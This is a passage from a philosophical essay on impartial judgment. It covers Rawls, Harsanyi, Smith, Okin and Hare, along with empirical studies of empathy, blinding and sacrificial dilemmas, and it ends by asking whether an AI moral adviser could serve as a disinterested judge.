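In the footbridge case, somebody dies whatever happens, so the worst outcome is equally bad either way. Maximin therefore favours neither option, and the obvious remaining consideration is the number of survivors. The ventilator case does not separate the principles either. If the worst-off person is the one with the shortest life, maximin favours the 25-year-old, because dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65. In the harvesting game, by contrast, the experimenters could divide the benefits in many ways, and they deliberately made raising the smallest harvest conflict with raising the total.

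The instructions differed as well. Huang and colleagues stated the odds and asked people what they would want for themselves, which is close to Harsanyi's procedure. Weidinger and colleagues described one principle as helping "the most disadvantaged", a phrase that suggests a reason for choosing it. In Study 5, which used neutral labels, the effect was no longer significant, although participants behind the veil still talked about fairness more than the others did. That study was small, so the wording may have created the effect or only strengthened it.

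Participants can also choose only from the principles the experimenter offers. Weidinger and colleagues offered two, and acknowledge that a mixture of them with a guaranteed minimum deserves a test. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose such a mixture when it was available. When a majority favors helping the worst-off in a two-way choice, it may therefore include many people who would have preferred a guaranteed minimum.

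Even perfect agreement would not show that the chosen principle is right. Frohlich and Oppenheimer come closest to claiming this. They argue that a choice has some ethical standing if people from different backgrounds make it while reasoning impartially, and they checked whether background explained the choices. Polish and North American students had different attitudes to luck, minorities and individual achievement, yet they chose income floors at similar rates. This is evidence that the result was not peculiar to one culture. But a larger sample would not show whether a choice made in ignorance has authority over people who now know their positions, because that is a moral question. If every group had voted to let the poorest starve, most of us would have doubted the procedure before giving up our objection. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence can inform the debate about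 fair procedures but cannot settle it.

### Hiding the parties from the judge

Outside the laboratory, institutions more often hide facts about the parties than facts about the judge. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) connects this practice with Rawls's veil. Orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen have hired more women. Scientific journals hide authors' and reviewers' names from each other. People sometimes blind themselves, too. After German reunification, citizens could read the files that the East German state had kept on them, but some, including the novelist Günter Grass, declined because they did not want to turn against an informer the state might have coerced.

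This kind of blinding can help a judge who has no stake in the outcome but is prejudiced against one of the parties. It works best when the hidden fact is irrelevant to the decision. A violinist's sex does not affect how well she plays, so a jury loses nothing it needs when she auditions behind a screen. Other facts are relevant to one decision but prejudicial in another. American courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record out of the decision about guilt, but they use it in sentencing.

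Hiding a fact does not always remove its influence. Hertwig and colleagues describe an algorithm that selected patients for extra medical care without information about their race. It used past spending on patients to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, hospitals and insurers had spent less on them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients.

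In other cases the hidden fact would have protected the group it concerns. Women released before trial reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk assessment that ignores sex overestimates the danger they pose and keeps more of them in jail. Similarly, the arbitrator in the land dispute cannot favour a friend if she does not know the families' names, but she will mistake the burial ground for pasture if nobody tells her about it.

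## Whether impartial judgment needs sympathy

Someone could tell the arbitrator that the strip of land is a burial ground, but Smith would have wanted her also to enter into the family's feelings about it. Rawls thought that theories built around a sympathetic judge tend to go wrong, and that people could arrive at impartial principles without sympathy.

### Rawls against the sympathetic spectator

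Rawls did not object to the bare idea of an impartial spectator. If "right" means whatever a rational, informed and impartial spectator would approve of, the spectator might well approve of Rawls's own two principles. But he complained that this definition gives no way to work out what the spectator would approve of. Theorists in Hume's tradition provide a way by giving the spectator perfect sympathy, and Rawls traced how this leads to utilitarianism.

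The spectator imagines himself in each person's place and reproduces that person's pleasure or pain in himself. His approval is a kind of pleasure, and the pains he shares offset the pleasures he shares. Once he has considered everyone, the strength of his approval therefore measures the net total of pleasure. If the three farmers' satisfaction were proportional to their harvests, he would approve more strongly of Plan A, which has the larger total.

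Rawls objected that this treats several people as if they were one. Someone who visits the dentist accepts a small pain to avoid a worse one later, which is sensible because both pains are hers. J. J. C. Smart, whom Rawls quotes, asked why it should not be just as rational to choose a pain for Jones in order to spare Robinson a toothache. Rawls's answer is that Jones gets the pain and none of the relief. A spectator who feels everyone's desires as his own overlooks this, because every gain and loss falls within his own mind. He chooses between people's interests as a business owner chooses which of two products to make. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" and "mistakes impersonality for impartiality".

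Rawls also doubted that love could settle a conflict. Advice to love all her grandchildren doesn't help a grandmother who can pay for only one of them to go to university. Rawls imagined a group in which everyone votes to do whatever everyone else wants. The group can't decide anything unless somebody first wants something else. He therefore preferred to achieve the effect of benevolence by combining mutual disinterest with the veil of ignorance, which also allowed him to assume less about human motives. He thought a theory of fully informed, benevolent parties would become too complicated to yield any definite principles.

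Rawls's criticism is strong against a spectator who adds up satisfactions, but sympathy does not require adding. Rawls himself considered an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel that shows this. A benevolent person has to choose principles for a society, knowing that he is about to split into all its members, each of whom will live a separate life. He loves them all as he loves himself, but none of them will experience both Jones's pain and Robinson's relief. Rawls was not sure what this person would choose, but he thought his own principles looked more plausible in this case than maximizing total satisfaction.

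Harsanyi's chooser can care only about himself and still maximize the sum of everyone's utility. Rawls's objection is therefore really to aggregation, which a theory can reach with or without sympathy.

### A reply on Smith's behalf

Rawls counted Smith among the great utilitarians. AdamSmithWorks' *Readings of Smith by Contemporary Political Philosophers* replies that Rawls could have said of Smith what he said of Hume, that he was not, strictly speaking, a utilitarian. Ben-Moshe (2021), in *Comprehensive or Political Liberalism?*, defends Smith more fully, pointing out that Smith's spectator does not maximize anything and condemns a poor man's theft from a rich man even when it does more good than harm.

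Smith's spectator also agrees with Rawls about malicious pleasures. Rawls wrote that a person who enjoys seeing others deprived of liberty has no claim at all to that enjoyment, whereas a utilitarian must count it, even if other people's suffering outweighs it. Smith's spectator can disregard it, just as he can disregard the shopkeeper's joy at the illness of his rival's child.

Ben-Moshe then argues that this spectator would support principles close to Rawls's. From the spectator's standpoint, each person is only one among many, so anyone who claims freedom of worship for herself must grant it to everyone else. Resentment also supports these principles. Smith compared the pursuit of wealth and honours to a race in which a man may run as hard as he can, but loses the spectators' indulgence if he throws down a competitor. Ben-Moshe thinks we would feel similar resentment on behalf of anyone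 who had fewer basic liberties than the rest.

He is more cautious about income. He expects the spectator to favour either equal shares or inequalities that do not unreasonably disadvantage the worst-off. He quotes Smith's remark in *The Wealth of Nations* that it is "but equity" for the people who feed, clothe and house everybody else to be tolerably well fed, clothed and housed themselves.

The argument about liberties is persuasive. The one about income depends on the word "unreasonably", but it doesn't settle whether a harvest of 2 unreasonably disadvantages the third farmer, which is what the others need to know. Ben-Moshe admits that he has not derived any specific principle, and replies that Rawls later conceded much the same about his own theory. He also proposes that people who have each taken up the spectator's standpoint should reach an agreement, which brings back part of the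 social contract. Unlike the parties in Rawls's version, they would know all the facts and care about one another.

Rawls also preferred the original position because he wanted the people whose claims conflict to choose the principles for settling them. Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, answers that this creates the need for a veil. People with something at stake have to imagine themselves out of their own position, whereas outsiders to a dispute are often impartial without trying. Frazer does not think that being an outsider is always enough, since parents are notoriously biased about their children's fights and a stranger can take an instant dislike to one side for no reason. But he thinks we should use outsiders' judgment when they have no favourites.

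Choosing disinterested judges is a sensible way to avoid favouritism. However, Frazer describes such judges as seeing the parties from far enough away to miss the differences that might lead them to favour one side. From that distance, they may also miss facts that matter to the dispute, such as that a piece of land is a burial ground and not pasture.

### Okin and the perspective of everybody

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought that Rawls's theory depended on the sympathy he had tried to do without. In 1989 she defended the original position against fellow feminists who considered it selfish and cold. Jaggar (2015), in *On Susan Moller Okin’s “Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice”*, reconstructs her argument. A person who does not know who she is has to think from the perspective "of everybody, in the sense of each in turn", rather than as nobody in particular. Okin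 held that this takes a considerable capacity for empathy and for learning from others what their lives are like. She added that the philosophers who use this method do know who they are, and that by agreeing to reason as if they did not, they show that they care about other people as much as about themselves.

Frazer, in *John Rawls*, supports Okin with the example of religious freedom. Rawls says that a party in the original position, who may turn out to be devout, will not risk her freedom of conscience for any economic gain. Frazer argues that she could never reach this refusal by weighing gains against losses, and that she must empathize with believers and understand what faith means in their lives.

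Yet she probably does not have to feel anything. She needs to know that many believers would sooner lose a great deal of money, or even their lives, than give up their religion, and an atheist can learn this from a history book. Once she knows it, self-interest is enough to make her protect freedom of worship, because she may be one of those believers. Rawls's parties need empathy even less than this suggests, since they compare positions by their liberties, income and other primary goods, and do not have to compare what each life is like from the inside. Okin's description suits Harsanyi's chooser better, because he must value every position as its occupant does.

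Imagination matters more for a real person who tries to reason this way, because nobody gives her a complete list of the facts. Suppose a city planner is revising the bus timetable and puts herself in the place of an office worker, a student and a pensioner. If she never thinks of a cleaner whose shift ends at four in the morning, she will not look up how many such cleaners there are. Once she has thought of them, she will learn more from a survey than from any amount of feeling. She also has to want a fair timetable, since she knows which bus she takes and could favour it. Rawls's imaginary parties cannot favour themselves, so they do not need that motive.

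Okin is therefore right that real people must care about something beyond their own interests before they will accept what they would have chosen behind the veil, but that something need not be sympathy. In his article on impartiality, Frazer notes that some people want to follow a fair rule for its own sake, whoever benefits. For example, a referee who hates bad refereeing may give a correct penalty against a team he pities.

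Jaggar grants that Okin corrected the mistaken belief that the original position assumes human beings are selfish. But she thinks Okin failed to reconcile justice with care. Feminists such as Carol Gilligan used "care" to mean responding to needs a person sees directly in someone she is dealing with, not a general concern for everyone.

Jaggar also argues that requiring the chooser to think as each person in turn removes the simplicity Rawls wanted. People differ in endless ways, so the chooser has to sort them into types before she can take up their perspectives, and the original position does not specify which types matter. Rawls had described the parties as heads of families, which kept them from asking whether the division of work within families was just. Okin corrected this, but critics then complained that her revised version still missed injustices to women that involved race, class,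 disability or sexual orientation. In her later work, Okin put more weight on discussion with actual people and quietly stopped using the original position.

This history suggests that a lack of feeling was not Rawls's main problem. He could have felt deeply for everyone he considered and still overlooked the women in those families, because he had not considered them as a separate group.

### Feeling for one child

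Psychologists have tested how sympathy affects judges who have no stake in a decision, though they usually study a narrower emotion than the one Smith described. The psychologist Daniel Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) defines empathic concern as an emotion, such as tenderness or compassion, that one person feels for another in need.

Batson and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, ran two experiments on whether this concern could make people act unjustly. In one, participants heard an interview with a terminally ill girl called Sheri Summers. A charity could relieve her suffering, but she was low on its waiting list, behind children who had waited longer or were in greater need. The experimenters had invented both the girl and the charity. They asked some participants to listen objectively, and others to try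 to feel the full impact of what Sheri had been through. All of them could then move her ahead of the other children.

About three-quarters of the participants who had tried to feel what Sheri felt wanted to move her up, compared with one-third of the others. The figures come from the psychologist Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy*, as quoted in Hot Air's *Why empathy is bad* (2016). In the other experiment, participants acted as supervisors who assigned tasks to workers. Those led to feel concern for one worker were more likely to favour that worker, even though they agreed with the other participants that such favouritism was less fair and less moral.

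None of these participants stood to gain anything, and Sheri was a stranger to them, but many favored her after imagining her feelings for a few minutes. This is good evidence that sympathy can bias a disinterested judge. It is weaker evidence about the judges Smith and Firth described, because the participants heard only from Sheri, whereas Firth's observer would have imagined every child on the list just as vividly. A third of those who tried to stay objective still put her ahead of the others, so hearing one child's story may be enough to create some bias.

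It is also unclear which group was behaving normally. In similar experiments, telling people to stay objective reduces their concern, while telling them to imagine a sufferer's feelings does not clearly raise it above the level reported by people given no instructions. If the same was true here, most of the difference came from people holding back their usual response. That would make the result more troubling, because people who hear a sad story in ordinary life are not usually told to be objective.

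Later researchers have studied the conflict between empathy and fairness with other tasks. In *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, Wang (2025) had 111 Chinese children aged 10 to 12 play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and both get nothing if the other refuses. Children led to feel concern for the other player were more likely to accept offers that gave them the smaller share and to reject offers that gave them the larger one. They also shared more when they could divide the resources as they liked. Concern made these children less selfish, but it also made them more willing to accept unfair treatment from the person they felt sorry for.

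*Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* examines how victims judge a punishment when they feel concern for the offender. It concludes that empathy's priority over restoring fairness "is not absolute", though all the participants were women. Neither experiment repeats the one about Sheri, but the three together suggest that concern for one person often competes with fairness, and that the outcome depends on the task.

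How people imagine someone else's situation may also matter. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* describes further experiments by Batson and colleagues, in which participants assigned a desirable task to themselves or another person. Participants who imagined the other person's feelings were more likely to give the task away, but those who imagined themselves in that person's place were not. This resembles the distinction Ben-Moshe finds in Smith between imagining oneself in another person's situation and imagining being that person.

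Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz doubt that morality should rely on empathy at all. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, concede that empathy favours people near to us and cannot take in large numbers of people. But they argue that we can partly correct for this, because imagining what someone feels is often voluntary. A person who wants to move Sheri up the list can choose to picture the child who would have to wait longer.

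That advice is good when the list is short, but it helps less with wrongs that have no identifiable victim. In a talk recorded in Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom gives as examples cheating on taxes and throwing litter out of a car window. Most people think these acts are wrong even though there is nobody in particular to feel sorry for, so they must have some other reason.

### Sacrificing one person to save more

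If feeling for one person can bias a judge, a colder judge might seem fairer. Psychologists had encouraged this idea by using the word "utilitarian" for the judgment that it is right to push one person off a footbridge to save five, which suggests that people who approve of the push care equally about everybody. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether they do in four online studies of Americans.

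In each study, participants judged several dilemmas in which someone could save a larger number of people by directly killing one person. They also completed questionnaires about other attitudes, including one that measured psychopathic traits in the general population with statements such as "I am not concerned about the losers." The table gives the main correlations from the first three studies. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

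| Study | Participants analysed | Measure compared with approval of the sacrifice | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Psychopathic traits | 0.29 |
| 1 | 194 | Leniency towards business misconduct, such as padding expenses | 0.25 |
| 2 | 283 | Amount of an imagined $100 bonus given to a charity for poor countries | −0.12 |
| 2 | 283 | Identification with all humanity | −0.10 (not significant) |
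| 3 | 190 | Belief in duties to distant poor people and future generations | 0.01 (not significant) |

If approving of the sacrifice reflected equal concern for everyone, the last three correlations should have been clearly positive. None was, and Kahane and colleagues found no positive relationship even after controlling for psychopathic traits.

In the fourth study, 232 people judged new dilemmas that stated which choice would do more good. In one, they judged whether it would be wrong to save one's own mother instead of an important peace negotiator. Again, people who approved of killing one person to save more were no more likely than others to think the greater good should come first.

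In the fourth study, people with more psychopathic traits were somewhat readier to put the greater good ahead of family or country, but less ready to give up anything of their own for strangers. Kahane and colleagues suggest that they simply had weaker attachments. Such a person could seem impartial when deciding about other people's families, but stop being impartial once his own money was at stake. The second study found a similar pattern. Participants high in these traits said they would be more likely to carry out a killing if it also saved their own lives, whereas for participants low in them this made no significant difference.

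These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.29 means that differences in psychopathic traits account for only about 8% of the variation in approval, and in the third study the two were unrelated. Many people surely approve of the push because they are thinking of the five people it would save. When participants in the fourth study could give up to $1 of real money to charity, neither their judgments nor their psychopathic traits were significantly related to the amount they gave.

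The studies do show that approval of such sacrifices is a poor measure of impartial concern. So in the veil experiments by Huang and colleagues, people who became more willing to approve of the push after imagining themselves as any of the six had not necessarily come to care more equally about everyone. The change among older people in the ventilator case is better evidence of impartiality, because it went against their own interest.

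In 2018, several of the same researchers published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that separately measures acceptance of harming some people to help more and impartial concern for everyone's welfare. In the general population, people who reported more impartial concern, which extends to distant strangers, tended to have more empathic concern, while those who were more accepting of harm tended to have less. Among moral philosophers, however, those who held one of the two attitudes tended to hold the other as well.

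### Moral knowledge with less feeling

Studying people with unusually little feeling for others tests more directly whether moral judgment requires such feeling. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked psychopathic offenders about acts that hurt someone, such as hitting another child, and acts that only break a convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that if no rule forbade either act, hitting would still be wrong but talking would be acceptable. Blair's psychopathic participants did not draw this distinction properly, which suggested that people need empathy to understand why harming others is wrong.

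However, those participants also treated breaches of convention as wrong even without a rule, and offenders who hope for release have a reason to condemn everything. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 offenders a version of the test that made this strategy less useful. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, although some components of the scores did. Maaike Cima and colleagues had found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged a set of moral dilemmas much as other people did. It therefore seems that many psychopathic people know which acts others consider wrong, but that this knowledge gives them little reason to avoid those acts.

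Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for emotion, has more specific effects. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six patients with such damage were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save more, but judged other kinds of moral dilemma normally. Kahane and colleagues point out that clinical groups with this pattern also punish unfair offers in the ultimatum game unusually often. They must give up money to do this, which someone who cared only about the total benefit would not do. These patients should therefore not be regarded as calmly calculating what is best for everyone.

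In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a man who made a series of disastrous decisions about his work and relationships after tumour surgery damaged this part of his brain. Yet when they questioned him about imaginary social and moral problems, he reasoned as well as anybody. He had grown up with ordinary emotions and had learned the rules before his operation. His case is consistent with Smith's theory, because the sympathy he felt before the operation could have supplied the rules he still applied.

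If Smith was right about where the rules come from, brain damage in infancy should harm moral knowledge more than brain damage in adulthood. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two adults who had suffered prefrontal injuries before they were sixteen months old. Both behaved badly, as patients injured in adulthood do, but they also reasoned poorly about moral questions, which those patients do not. This fits Smith's account, but two cases cannot establish it, and early brain damage may disrupt learning in many ways unrelated to sympathy.

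At the other extreme, psychologists have studied two unusually generous groups: people who donated an organ to a stranger, and effective altruists, who try to give their money wherever the evidence suggests it will do the most good. When they compared both groups with similar people from the general population, a combination of empathy and reasoning often predicted the greatest willingness to treat everyone's welfare impartially. This counts against the idea that people become impartial by caring less, although it does not show that either trait causes the generosity.

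Someone running the charity's waiting list who wanted to follow the rules could treat Sheri fairly without feeling anything for her, as long as the rules were good. But whoever wrote those rules had to decide how to weigh a month of severe pain against a year of waiting. To do that well, they would have needed to learn from the children and their parents what such a month is like.

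## Whether one mind can imagine what matters to everyone

To get closer to knowing what a month of severe pain is like for a seven-year-old, an adult would have to imagine being the child, with the child's fears and no clear idea of how long a month is. If she only pictured herself in the hospital bed, she would still have her own patience and her understanding of what the doctors are doing, and the child has neither. R. M. Hare based a theory of moral reasoning on the more demanding exercise of imagining being the other person.

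### The trumpet player and his neighbour

Hare adapted an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite about a man who wants to play his trumpet and a neighbour who can't stand the sound. *Perspective Taking and Moral Evaluation* (Herold, 2014) uses it to show why the Golden Rule needs care. If the player imagines himself next door with his own love of the trumpet, he will see no problem. He has to imagine having his neighbour's tastes. George Bernard Shaw made the same point when he advised against doing to others as you would have them do to you, because "their tastes may not be the same."

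In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued from this kind of imagining to utilitarianism. He held that a moral judgment expresses what the speaker prefers, all things considered. He also held that it commits the speaker to the same judgment about any case with the same general features, including one in which he is the neighbour and hates trumpets. Herold thinks many philosophers, including Rawls, would accept something like the second claim.

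Hare's next claim is the disputed one. He thought that if the player fully imagines what the noise is like for his neighbour, he will acquire a preference, as strong as the neighbour's, about what should happen if he were in the neighbour's place. Suppose the player's wish to play has a strength of 4 and the neighbour's wish for quiet has a strength of 7. Once the player has fully imagined the neighbour's position, he also has a wish of strength 7 that nobody should play if he were the neighbour. He weighs the two wishes as he would any others of his own, and puts the trumpet away. If he did the same for everyone his playing affects, he would choose whatever best satisfied their preferences overall.

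No human being could take on the preferences of everyone in a society and weigh them against one another. Hare therefore described an "archangel", a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, which could do so. Firth's observer must also imagine everything relevant as vividly as if perceiving it, but it need not come to want what each person wants.

### Understanding a preference without sharing it

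Hare defended the disputed claim with an imaginary conversation about a man whose neck is being broken. A bystander says he knows just how this feels but wouldn't mind in the least if somebody did it to him. Hare thought we would conclude that the bystander either did not know how it feels or was not sincere, and that we could expose him by offering to do it to him.

This is convincing about severe pain, because knowing what such pain is like includes knowing how badly one would want it to stop. Other preferences transfer less easily. Herold quotes Bernard Williams, who knew that if his house caught fire, he would think of almost nothing but getting his family out. This gave him a good reason to plan an escape, but his wish to get them out was much weaker while he planned than it would be in a fire, and he saw nothing irrational in that. Brandt made a similar point about thirst. A dehydrated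 body sends signals to the brain that make a drink attractive, and a person who only imagines being dehydrated doesn't receive those signals, however vividly they imagine it.

Hare replied that these examples show only how hard it is to represent an absent experience fully. He said the link between full representation and having the preference was conceptual, so facts about human psychology could not refute it. But if a person fully represents a preference only once she has acquired an equal one, then full representation involves more than knowledge, and Hare needs to explain why a good judge must have it.

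Herold doubts that understanding another person's desire requires us to give it weight. We can imagine being a man with a strong desire to commit rape, and understand how strong it is, while still wanting somebody to stop us if we were that man. We give his desire no weight, and Herold thinks we are right to do so. The absence of a preference can also mislead a judge. Sen observed that people who live with severe and lasting inequality often learn to want very little, so an ideal judge like Hare's archangel, who copied their preferences, would find little to put right.

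Hare answered such cases by saying that it is useful for people to regard a rapist's pleasures as unworthy of consideration, and that thoughtful utilitarians would bring up their children to feel that way. But he thought the feeling was strictly mistaken, because the archangel must weigh all rational and fully informed preferences equally. Herold replies that this explains why the feeling is useful but gives no one who shares it a reason to think it wrong. He seems right. Adding up the two preferences is a sensible way to settle the trumpet case because both are of a kind that deserves weight, but the player cannot find that out by imagining them more vividly.

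### Whose preferences rank the lives

Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, faces a similar task. Suppose he could be either the player or the neighbour. Each man's choices between gambles give a scale for his own evenings, but they do not show how to weigh a unit on one man's scale against a unit on the other's, as with the farmers. The chooser has to decide whether it would be worse to be a trumpet lover without his trumpet or a trumpet hater who has to listen to one.

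To decide that, he needs some preference of his own between the two positions, and it is hard to see where he could get it. If he relies on his actual tastes, the result will depend on who is choosing. A contemplative person and an ambitious one may disagree about whether they would rather be a contented monk or a contented stockbroker, even if both know everything about the two lives. If he puts all his own tastes aside, as Harsanyi wanted, he has no basis for ranking the lives. Harsanyi's view that the same psychological laws govern everyone may explain why the neighbour hates trumpets and the player loves them, but it does not settle which of them the chooser should prefer to be.

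He might compare how the two evenings feel and ignore what the men want. This works well enough for comparing a headache with a pleasant meal. It is harder when two lives differ in nearly everything, and one might think that only a person who had lived both could judge between them.

### A sheltered life and a worldly one

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati have argued that even this would not be enough. They were criticizing the theory that what is good for a person is whatever she would want for herself if she fully understood all the lives open to her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach was unworkable. If he is right about one person's possible lives, the problem is worse for an observer who has to take in everybody's lives.

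Suppose Ruth, who is eighteen and has never left her mountain village, can either stay there or become a foreign correspondent. We ask an idealized Ruth, who can try out both lives, to advise her. According to Sobel, a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, so the idealized Ruth cannot rely on a description.

The adviser lives as a correspondent first and then returns to the village with her memories. The autumn fair now looks small to her, or perhaps wonderfully peaceful after two wars. For the Ruth who never leaves, it is the most exciting day of the year, partly because she has never seen anything bigger, and the adviser can no longer experience it that way. Reversing the order doesn't help, because a correspondent who remembers growing old in a village cannot arrive on her first night train as dazzled as she would have been at eighteen without those memories.

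The psychologists Tversky and Griffin describe a milder version of this effect in *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*. They point out that remembering a memorable event brings a person pleasure or pain, but the event also changes the standard by which she judges later ones. A marvellous holiday may cheer her up for years and still make the next one disappointing.

Sobel therefore considered an adviser who forgets each life before she begins the next and recovers all her memories at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, summarizes Sobel's objections. This adviser experiences each life as Ruth would, but she can compare the lives only after her memories return, when she sees the village differently. She remembers that the fair thrilled her, much as an adult remembers being thrilled by a toy train. She must decide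 whether to count the thrill at full strength or discount it as the correspondent would, and she cannot settle this from her experience of the two lives. Sobel also feared that the procedure might drive her mad.

Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach does not change a person's tastes. She can fully appreciate either life only if she is already the right sort of person for it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Harsanyi's chooser is in the same position once he has put his own tastes aside.

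Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her argument does not affect a theory based on what a person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing.

Living a life also may not make someone the best judge of it. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that if he were a heroin addict he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he wouldn't want an adviser to treat this as a reason to give him any. A good adviser should know about the craving without giving in to it. On this view, the idealized Ruth doesn't have to feel everything from the inside. But she then has to judge both lives by some standard of her own, and a villager and a correspondent might well disagree about what it should be.

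### Asking people instead

Iris Marion Young thought it was misguided even to try to imagine other people's lives. As La Caze (2008) summarizes her view in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*, Young (1997) argued in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* that people's histories and social positions differ too much for anyone to understand others by imagining herself in their place. Someone who tries is likely to project her own fears and wishes onto other people, so she needs to ask them.

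Disability is a good test. A man who has always walked may imagine using a wheelchair as his present life without the stairs to his flat and his Sunday hike, while a woman who has used one for fifteen years may think of it mainly as how she gets to work. *Moral imagination, disability and embodiment* (Mackenzie and Scully, 2007) questions the common assumption that a well-informed person can close this gap by imagination, because we imagine with the bodies we have. Even if we try to imagine being the other person and not just being in her situation, our own bodies limit the feelings we can call up.

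Such mistakes can affect who gets medical treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* describes a dispute over Oregon's 1992 proposal to ration services under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The proposal relied partly on a measure of quality of life, and critics worried that taking disabilities into account would be discriminatory. If people who had never used a wheelchair rated life in one by imagining it, and dreaded what they imagined, patients who used wheelchairs without that dread could be given lower priority for treatment.

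In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young recommended that citizens tell one another about the experiences that come with their different social positions, instead of setting those differences aside. She thought this would correct the biases that arise when one group's partial perspective dominates how a problem is defined.

But a listener still has to understand what people tell him. Suppose a wheelchair user tells an architect that the step-free entrance, which is round the back by the bins, makes her feel like a delivery. The architect has always used the front door, and if he imagines nothing, he will hear only a complaint about distance. *Social-epistemic practice and the limits of imagination* (2022) considers it unlikely that anyone could avoid using imagination when trying to understand another person. It describes a more modest role for imagination, proposed by the philosopher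 Anita Avramides. On her account, the architect uses imagination to combine things he already knows, such as what the woman has told him and how he felt when a restaurant once seated him beside the kitchen. He does not have to see the building through her eyes. Huntington (2016), in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency*, also hopes that people can come to appreciate real differences without projecting stereotypes onto other groups.

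The reply to Young is correct, but it does not show that a judge can work everything out alone. The architect needed imagination to understand the woman's complaint, but he would never have thought of it if she had not made it. Asking also has limits. People who have learned to want very little may say they are content, and an infant cannot answer.

### Doing without a perfect imagination

Perhaps a judge does not have to get every comparison right. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument on LessWrong, concludes that the argument fails if the judge is allowed to make mistakes. One reader compares two people who each live for a single day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. A judge can tell which day is better without living both. Another reader suggests that some lives may have no definite ranking, just as some heads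 are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

Approximate imagining is enough for Smith's spectator, who never had to know everything. Herold even thinks the limits of our imagination help such a spectator, because someone who cannot fully share another person's rage can assess it more calmly. But approximate imagining helps Firth less. Another comment on the summary quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who points out that we charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to match a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong. Firth's observer is like a watch that determines the time, since its reactions determine what is right. Firth could accept that there is no right answer about Ruth's two lives, but he could not say that his observer had got the answer roughly right.

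Another possibility is to replace the single judge with several. The LessWrong essay, about how an AI system might work out what people would want if they knew more, borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Its members would be versions of one person who had developed in different ways, and they would vote and trade with one another. The village Ruth and the correspondent could each speak for the life she knows without having to forget anything. However, no member would have the experience to compare her life with all the others, and the outcome might depend on how many seats each kind of Ruth received. A commenter asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person if it is not an accepted way to compare the well-being of different people.

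A panel like this suits Sen's version of the impartial spectator, in which people from distant societies compare their views. It could also stand in for Firth's observer on questions where all its members agree. It would not work for Harsanyi, whose chooser has to put everyone's gains and losses on one scale.

Rawls avoids most of these difficulties because his parties compare people's shares of primary goods rather than their inner lives. In his lecture *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon argues that moral argument generally works this way. When we assess one another's claims, we usually rely on shared standards shaped by what we think people owe one another, rather than on the ideas of well-being that people use to evaluate their own lives. Examples of such standards are Rawls's primary goods and Sen's capabilities, which include being healthy and being able to take part in social life.

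On this view, a judge needs only a reliable ranking of harms. The residents of the trumpet player's building could agree that losing a night's sleep is worse than losing an hour's practice, and forbid playing after ten o'clock, without knowing exactly how much anyone hates the trumpet. This would not satisfy Harsanyi, because a ranking does not show whether one person's lost sleep is worse than five people's lost practice. The ranking also has to include the right harms, and the rule has to cover the right hours. If the neighbour works nights and sleeps in the afternoon, the rule will not protect him unless somebody asks about his hours.

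## Whether an AI system is a disinterested judge

The residents could ask an AI system to write the rule about the trumpet. It has no flat in the building and does not sleep, so no set of hours suits it better than another. It could also ask every neighbour about their hours without tiring. Philosophers suggested using software this way several years before chatbots could discuss moral problems at any length.

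### An adviser that uses its owner's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu gave the idea its best-known form. They thought people often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack time and information. A shopper who cares about animals may not know how the hens lived, and may choose eggs by the packaging. An artificial moral adviser would ask which values matter to her, collect the facts about the farms and name the eggs that fit her values best. It would have no interests or emotions, and it would give the same advice whenever the values and facts were the same.

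The adviser avoids Firth's difficulty in picking out the relevant facts by letting the user decide what is relevant. All its advice is therefore conditional on the user's principles. It could give the trumpet player and his neighbour opposite advice and be correct both times, which Firth's absolutism rules out. The adviser can help each man to be consistent, but it cannot settle their dispute.

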